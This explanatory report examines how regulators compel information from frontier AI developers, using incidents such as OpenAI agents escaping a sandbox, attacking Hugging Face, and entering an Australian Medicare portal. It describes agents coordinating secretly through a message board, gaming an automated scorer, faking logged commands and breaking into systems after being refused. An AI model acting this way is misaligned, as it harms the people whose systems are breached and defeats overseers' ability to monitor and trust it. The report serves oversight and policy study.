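# How regulators obtain information from frontier AI developers: from voluntary requests to compulsory notices

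## What regulators ask for and how a request becomes compulsory

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that wants to know what those models can do, or why one of them caused harm, has to get most of its facts from the company that built it. The government can ask for the information, or pass a law requiring developers to report certain events unprompted. It can also serve a written order for documents, question staff under legal compulsion, or demand access to the model. A company that refuses may face no penalty, a fine or criminal prosecution, depending on the country and the statute. Several of the statutes in use deal with consumer protection or social media, and legislators did not write them with AI models in mind.

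Regulators in other fields can often check a company's claims independently, as when an environmental inspector samples the river below a factory. Outsiders can't do this for a model that a developer runs only on its own servers, because they can neither query it nor watch what it does, and the written records stay inside the company. Kolt and Brass start from this imbalance in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They argue that the organisations building frontier systems have the up-to-date safety information, and that governments would see new risks more clearly if developers reported it to them.

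### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. The company ran them as agents, so each copy used tools to work through a long task without a person approving every step. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity in order to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to the outside, to contain them.

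Agents escaped the sandbox and reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the internal server from which they fetched software packages. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with user credentials they had found online. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert pointed OpenAI's staff towards their own agents. OpenAI had held the best evidence of the attack for about a week without recognising it. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

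OpenAI then invited in METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the two sources they had. The first was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from Artifactory, which the agents had turned into a message board by writing messages as folder names. These entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. About 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

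Without those logs, outsiders misjudged both the number of agents and their purpose. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, relying on press coverage and Hugging Face's interim technical report (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They knew that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 attacker actions, but they referred to a single "OpenAI's agent" and thought it was trying to steal an answer key. METR found hundreds of agents with a different purpose. Within hours of setting up the Artifactory board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers without solving the tasks. They expected the automated scorer to reject answers they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own servers, which held no copy of the board.

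OpenAI reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file, and that by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and repaired it. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before the main sequence of events began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), using dates that OpenAI had chosen to publish, described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

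### The records a developer holds

A regulator's first source is usually the system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model. System cards are therefore of little help with unreleased models. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model, which OpenAI had not released.

Most of what a regulator would want after an incident is in the developer's internal safety records: unpublished risk assessments, incident logs, tests of safeguards, and decisions about whether to release a model or halt a test. For example, the advice of 27 June was a judgement, and the messages between the people who made it would show what they knew at the time. Evaluation data is separate from these records and consists of the tasks, transcripts, scores and logs that a test produces. It shows what the model did but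 may contain very little about what staff thought of the model's behaviour.

In an incident report, the company chooses what to include from both. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents and the examples of agents' messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's report on the same attack includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

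Findings from an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its incidents, are more independent than the developer's own, but how much more depends on the terms of access. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and kept the right to redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR's work did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's own investigation. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. A regulator with legal powers does not depend on developers inviting it in.

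An attorney general's office that obtained the files METR reviewed would still have to read them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. METR caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled METR's staff. The office would need its own way to review the files, and might end up relying on the developer's model to investigate the developer.

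### From a letter to a demand

The table sets out the usual steps in order of increasing force. Few laws contain all of them, and a regulator may skip some.

| Step | Who starts it | What it can obtain | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | A regulator or legislator, by letter | Whatever the company agrees to hand over | No legal penalty, though a binding demand may come next |
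| Standing reporting duty | The developer, when an event or date fixed by law arrives | The items that the law lists, such as an incident report | Usually a fine or civil penalty |
| Information notice | The regulator, in writing | Specified documents and written answers by a set date | A fine, a court order or a prosecution |
| Compulsory interview | The regulator, by summoning a named person | Spoken answers, in some systems under oath | A court order or a prosecution, which can fall on the person |
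| Inspection or model access | The regulator, often after trying the milder steps | Entry to premises and systems, or the means to test the model | A fine, or in some systems a warrant to enter |

**Voluntary requests.** The letter of 3 August asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material and to stop the kind of evaluation that had gone wrong. The attorneys general could not enforce either request by letter, but they warned that failing to preserve records could bring sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence, if they later went to court. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent a second letter on 9 September. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that it contained 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026)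 lists source code, communications, incident records and OpenAI's agreements with its outside auditors among the documents he sought. Hawley's letter was also a request, and compelling OpenAI to comply would take a subpoena, a formal order to produce evidence or to testify.

Hawley also wanted a complete timeline with timestamps. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI had said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. At every step described below, a regulator can ask for a record that does not yet exist, and the dispute is then about how much work the company must do to create it.

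The main attraction of a standing reporting duty is that it works even when the regulator doesn't know that anything has happened. The difficulty is defining what triggers it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as any event that caused real-world harm or could have done so (a near miss). It adds that experts had not agreed on a common definition by July 2025. Three US agencies used a different test in voluntary guidance published in October 2026, as Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. The agents' takeover of Artifactory in late June would probably have met that definition, two weeks before they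 touched Hugging Face. A duty triggered only by harm to outsiders would not have produced a report until July.

A developer cannot report an event it has not noticed, however the event is defined. Hoefer gives the example of a model at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. He also points out that a candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which would be as useful to a prosecutor or an opposing lawyer as to a safety researcher. Companies therefore have a reason to report promptly but say little.

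An **information notice** is a binding written demand from a regulator for specified documents or answers by a set date. Seventeen days after the joint letter, one of its signatories sent OpenAI such a demand. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) made 16 requests under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, with a deadline of 10 a.m. on 14 September. Much of it repeats the letter's list of material to preserve, which OpenAI now had to produce. The subpoena also required OpenAI to name every employee involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it, name everyone who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and describe in detail the safety measures in force. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to say who had destroyed it, when and why. It also had to send any new material that turned up later.

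Other laws give the notice a more standard form. Under the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which governs services such as social media and search, a notice must describe the information, explain why the regulator Ofcom requires it, and set out the consequences of not complying, whereas the Alabama subpoena names no penalty for refusal. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission issue a similar demand, called a request for information. The Commission's summary of *Article 91* says that the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to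 Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies.

**Compulsory interviews.** In a compulsory interview, a named person must by law attend and answer questions. The nine OpenAI researchers METR spoke with in some depth were all free to decline. The dispute over the June warning shows why a regulator might want to compel interviews. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Hawley, looking at the same period, concluded that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and let the tests continue. METR's report cannot settle this dispute because it did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings. Emails might settle it, but if they don't, an investigator would have to question the people who were on call that day, and could use the names Alabama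 demanded to identify whom to summon.

**Inspection and model access.** Some questions have no answer in existing documents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent would have gone further under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced its misbehaviour. Answering the first question requires experiments on the model, but METR could not run any on the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to research access. The AI Act has a separate provision for evaluating models. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access through an API (a software connection for sending the model queries) or to the source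 code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the EU's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, and says the Office's power to compel begins on 2 August 2026.

### Lawful grounds for holding back

A binding demand has limits, and companies negotiate over those limits long before anyone mentions a penalty. The limits vary between courts and statutes, but the basic ideas are common to most legal systems.

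- **Relevance:** the regulator may seek only what bears on its legal functions, as when the *Online Safety Act 2023* confines Ofcom to information that it requires for its online safety work.
- **Proportionality:** the burden of answering must be reasonable in view of what the regulator stands to learn.
- **Legal privilege:** a company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, though the Alabama Attorney General's Office wanted a list of every document held back on this ground, with its author, date and subject.
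- **Self-incrimination:** a person may decline to give answers that would expose them to prosecution, a protection that US law does not extend to companies.
- **Trade secrets:** commercial sensitivity seldom excuses a refusal to a regulator, but it restricts what the regulator may publish or pass on.

Intellectual property is a much weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator with a valid demand than it is under voluntary access. OpenAI withheld details from METR's readers on intellectual property grounds, including some context on how it had trained and used the research model. A regulator with a valid demand would normally see such details anyway, and the intellectual property argument would affect only who else could see them.

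### What a refusal costs

A company that withholds information without a lawful ground may face one of three kinds of sanction. One is an administrative fine, which the regulator imposes without a trial and the company can challenge in court afterwards. Fines for refusing the European Commission access to a model are of this type.

American agencies more often need a court order to compel compliance. An agency generally cannot punish a company for ignoring its subpoena, so it asks a judge to order the company to comply. If the company disobeys that order, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose mounting fines or, in extreme cases, jail a responsible individual. In practice, a company can present its objections to a judge before it risks any penalty. This can delay an investigation by months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model under investigation.

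Criminal offences go further because a conviction can bring a criminal record and, under some laws, imprisonment for individuals. The *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence to fail to comply with an information notice. The accused has a defence if compliance was not reasonably practicable at the time and they have since taken all reasonable steps to comply. Giving materially false information is a separate offence under the same section, and a company that knowingly lies cannot put this right later, as it often can with a late answer.

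Destroying records is a third kind of wrong. Depending on the law, it may be a crime, or it may lead a court to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. It can happen before any notice arrives, so the attorneys general first asked for records to be preserved.

These rules assume that a person did the lying or deleting, but AI agents appear to have falsified some of the Hugging Face logs. METR estimates that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, and METR saw no successful deletion of logs, but it could not rule it out. Alabama's subpoena came with an affidavit for an OpenAI employee to sign under oath. The signatory must vouch for the completeness of the answers "to the best of my knowledge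 and belief", but a later paragraph, on whether anyone has falsified or altered the company's documents, has no such qualification, so an honest employee who had those transcripts would have had trouble signing the affidavit as written.

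## Voluntary testing agreements with government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models, often before public release. Neither can compel a developer to supply a model or a document. They work through agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary. A developer would face no legal penalty for refusing to sign one, or for signing and then ceasing to cooperate.

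These agreements grew out of looser, voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration began collecting from AI companies in July 2023. Sixteen companies had joined by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, which was to receive their major new models before and after release. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 launch and shared the results with the American institute.

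### What developers hand over

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI could then test models from five developers before release, the other two being OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK institute at the same time. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work would include assessing safeguards as well as testing models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

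CAISI has described the terms of its agreements only in outline. It can evaluate a model before and after release and do research with the developer, in classified settings if necessary. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can't find out whether a model is able to write an attack on a power grid if it refuses to try.

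The timing of access also matters. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and later the final candidates for launch (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training. They let testers begin before the model is finished, but testers still need the final version because further training may change the results.

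CAISI's announcement refers to information-sharing but does not mention incident logs, records of release decisions or other internal safety records. The agreements seem designed to show a government what a model can do, and they provide for much less disclosure of what the company knew or decided. Their terms can also change with the administration. CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce and America's AI Action Plan.

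### Who got to test Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The company feared that hackers would exploit it, so it limited access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, so they could find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers found them. The UK institute also received the model. By May it was the only body of its kind in Europe to have tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

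The European Commission had no access to Anthropic's model, although it had a law on frontier models. It had held "four to five meetings" with the company, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not speculate on whether they would lead anywhere. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question. OpenAI had offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, unprompted. Regnier publicly contrasted the two companies, which was one of the few ways the Commission could apply pressure before its power to compel took effect on 2 August. The Commission had not yet decided who would receive OpenAI's model. Regnier said the candidates included the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital directorate.

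In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed "productive meetings" about the offer. Most of the terms were still open. diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reports that one of them was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. A public agency that connects a developer's model to its own software may reveal that software's weaknesses to the developer.

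The EU also needed American approval, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays reporting by CNBC. Unnamed sources added that the US government had at first opposed giving the model to any foreign government because it wanted to keep the country's technological lead. The White House later restricted foreign access to Mythos, then eased the restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over what ENISA could have.

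On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by that date. The Commission could by then have tried to demand access formally under Article 92 of the AI Act, but Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement".

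The agreement did not cover Mythos 5.1, the newest version. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the UK institute did not have 5.1 either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original version. If that is right, the institute's early cooperation did not guarantee it access to the next model.

### What testing has produced

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. System cards usually don't cover such models. The public has learned little from the tests, because CAISI announced the total without naming a model or reporting a score. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and the company decides when that applies. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in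 August 2026, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics.

Outside testers sometimes discover things they did not set out to measure. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls and to the models' growing abilities. An institute that accepts a model without its safeguards therefore has to contain it, which OpenAI itself had failed to do a month earlier.

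Even a regulator with complete access to the scores would have doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results have more sources of variation when many agents interact than when a single model is tested. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents passing messages to one another, and a test of one copy of the model could easily have missed that behaviour.

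The American institute's independence is also in some doubt. In November AP (2026) wrote, citing unnamed sources, that staff at the institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. A developer that shares an unreleased model with the institute may now be unsure who else will learn about it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

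On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in reply. Both offered far more than the government institutes' agreements describe. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

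Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it told AFP that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources" (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears not to meet the first condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

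Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, doubts that METR is independent, citing its links with people who work for or have invested in Anthropic. METR says neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, though it used OpenAI's computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

The argument then moved to publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of them said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full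 reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But a description of how a developer trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaved.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. The table draws mainly on those terms.

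| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
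| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, in Goodfire's words | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring tool had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how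 it limits the conclusions.

Critics replied that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation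 is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the objection.

### How far agreement can go

The best argument for voluntary access is that it is faster. The UK institute was testing Mythos while the Commission was still holding meetings about it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR published its findings in August, before the deadline for answering Alabama's subpoena. Companies also have reasons to allow outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments confirm its safety claims and guard against blind spots. A company that believes this will want the tester to see the difficult cases.

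Voluntary testers can also go into great technical depth. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. A regulator drafting an information notice has to specify what it wants, but may not know which of these records exist or which matter. An assessor who works beside the researchers can ask follow-up questions the same day if an answer is incomplete.

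The claim that people are more candid when no prosecutor is involved is plausible but harder to assess. An engineer has less to fear from METR than from an attorney general, but the employer can still punish the engineer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Employees who believe his account will say less to the next assessor, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

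The main weakness of voluntary access is that the developer chooses what the outsider sees. OpenAI chose which training run METR would study and which employees Apollo could meet. Each choice may have a sound security reason, but an outsider cannot confirm this without seeing what the company left out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it also means that the public may not hear of a failure until the company can describe it as solved.

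A developer can also stop cooperating without formally withdrawing. It can release a new model and not invite the institute to test it. Anthropic reportedly did this to the British institute with Mythos 5.1. An institute that depends on developers' invitations has a reason to avoid offending them, and METR admitted to a similar worry when it drafted its Hugging Face report.

Voluntary access therefore works best when the developer also wants to know the answer, as it usually does about a model's abilities. It is a poor way to find out whether a company ignored a warning or broke its own rules. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. A follow-on study, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to run for about eight weeks in early 2027, comes closest. Transluce should learn from it how test results inform decisions to release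 a model.

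## Australia after the Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the government in September. Australian law set no deadline for a developer in its position, so OpenAI could choose when to report the incident. Several Australian regulators can demand information from technology companies, but none clearly had authority over this incident. The government has promised new legislation and plans to introduce it in 2027.

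### How Australia found out

OpenAI was running the agent on an unreleased model and had given it the task of collecting Australian public health data from the internet. According to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, the portal refused the agent access several times before the agent found its own way in. It could then open non-public files and write data to the internal server. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and Reuters, says that the agent also got into three other systems. The premier of New South Wales later said that an OpenAI bot had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau.

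OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of misaligned activity, meaning things its models were not supposed to do. On 10 September it emailed a government agency's general address, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC's reporting. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes, and the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre. The Guardian found that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

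Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September and heard nothing about the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said Altman did not know about it at the time, although others at the company did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review the same day. The *Terms of Reference* asked the reviewers to consider when and how companies should report AI incidents, what information AI firms should have to share during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were a sufficient deterrent. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have handled its response better.

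The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that notifying the authorities was at their discretion, and said they would support a legal duty to do so. Kwon said that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply". Anthropic's head of safeguards, David Orr, said that the company had been investigating its own agents since the Hugging Face attack and had found no breaches of Australian government systems. Australia had to rely on his account, as it had relied on OpenAI's.

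A reporting deadline would have shortened only the weeks between OpenAI's discovery of the breach in August and its email of 10 September, which were just part of the delay. A duty triggered only by serious harm might not have applied, because Albanese called the incident's direct implications minor, and both he and OpenAI say the agent obtained no personal information.

### What a parliamentary committee can compel

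Parliament was the first Australian institution to question the companies in public. Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator who chairs a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, wanted Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear in person. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that both received written requests to attend a hearing in Canberra on 1 October.

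These were invitations, which a witness can decline without penalty, and Australian committees nearly always begin with one. If the witness refuses, the committee can issue a summons, a formal order to attend or to produce documents. This power comes from section 49 of the Constitution, which gave each house of Parliament the powers of the British House of Commons, and the houses delegate it to their committees. A person who ignores a summons may be in contempt of Parliament. The committee can't punish them itself but must report the matter to its house. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, the house can impose up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for an individual and A$25,000 for a company. Prison is very unlikely, because neither house has jailed anyone since 1955, and the maximum fine would be negligible for a company planning a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney.

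A summons is also of little use against someone who stays abroad. Altman and Amodei work in the United States, where Australian officials cannot enforce a summons, so the Senate would have to wait until one of them visited Australia. A committee can more easily summon a developer's local staff. Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, David Masters, gave evidence on 6 October, and no compulsion was reported. But local policy staff are unlikely to have read an agent's logs or taken part in a decision in San Francisco about whom to notify. The relevant documents are usually abroad as well.

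Parliamentary evidence is also of limited use to a regulator because the Parliamentary Privileges Act stops anyone from relying on it in court to prove a case. A prosecutor would have had to prove what Kwon admitted from other sources. The hearings were still worth holding because they established that the companies regarded notification as optional, and that part of OpenAI knew about the breach while its chief executive was meeting the deputy prime minister.

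### The notices that already existed

Three Australian regulators could already send a company an information notice that carries legal penalties for not complying. Each can do so only for the purposes of its own statute.

| Regulator and law | What it can demand | Penalty for refusal | Why it fits the incident badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner, Online Safety Act 2021 | A report on how an online service meets the government's safety expectations | Civil penalties of up to A$825,000 a day | The law protects people who use online services, and this model had no public users |
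| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, Privacy Act 1988 | Information, documents and answers under oath about a suspected breach of privacy | A civil penalty, or prosecution of a company that refuses repeatedly | The agent reportedly obtained no personal information |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), Competition and Consumer Act 2010 | Information, documents and evidence under oath about a suspected breach of competition or consumer law | A fine or up to two years in prison | A break-in is not in itself a breach of competition or consumer law |

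In October 2025, eight months before the breach, the eSafety Commissioner sent compulsory notices to four providers of AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner: Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI. They had to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from material encouraging suicide or self-harm. An Australian regulator can therefore put binding questions about safeguards to AI companies based overseas. ChatGPT has millions of users and might well receive a similar notice, but the questions would have to be about the safety of those users, which has little to do with an unreleased model attacking a server during a research task.

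Privacy law comes closer, because it already deals with unauthorised access to data. It also requires organisations to report breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm. However, this duty falls on the organisation that held the information, which here was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) describes newer laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but these also place the duty on the victim. The government learned of this intrusion from OpenAI, so a duty on the agency would not have revealed it sooner.

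The ACCC has the strongest of these powers. Under section 155 of its Act, it can demand written information and documents and summon a person to a compulsory interview. Refusing to comply or knowingly giving false or misleading information is a criminal offence. A person cannot refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, though the law restricts how prosecutors may use the answers against them. The ACCC must first have reason to believe that the recipient can provide information about a possible breach of the laws it enforces. It could perhaps have used this power if OpenAI's marketing had misled Australian customers about the safety of its models. The notice would then have had to relate to those marketing claims, and OpenAI could have objected that the June logs of an unreleased model were not relevant to them.

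The police might have had a better way to obtain information, since investigators who suspect a crime can apply for search warrants. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but the police's answer does not establish this, because they had not investigated. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking".

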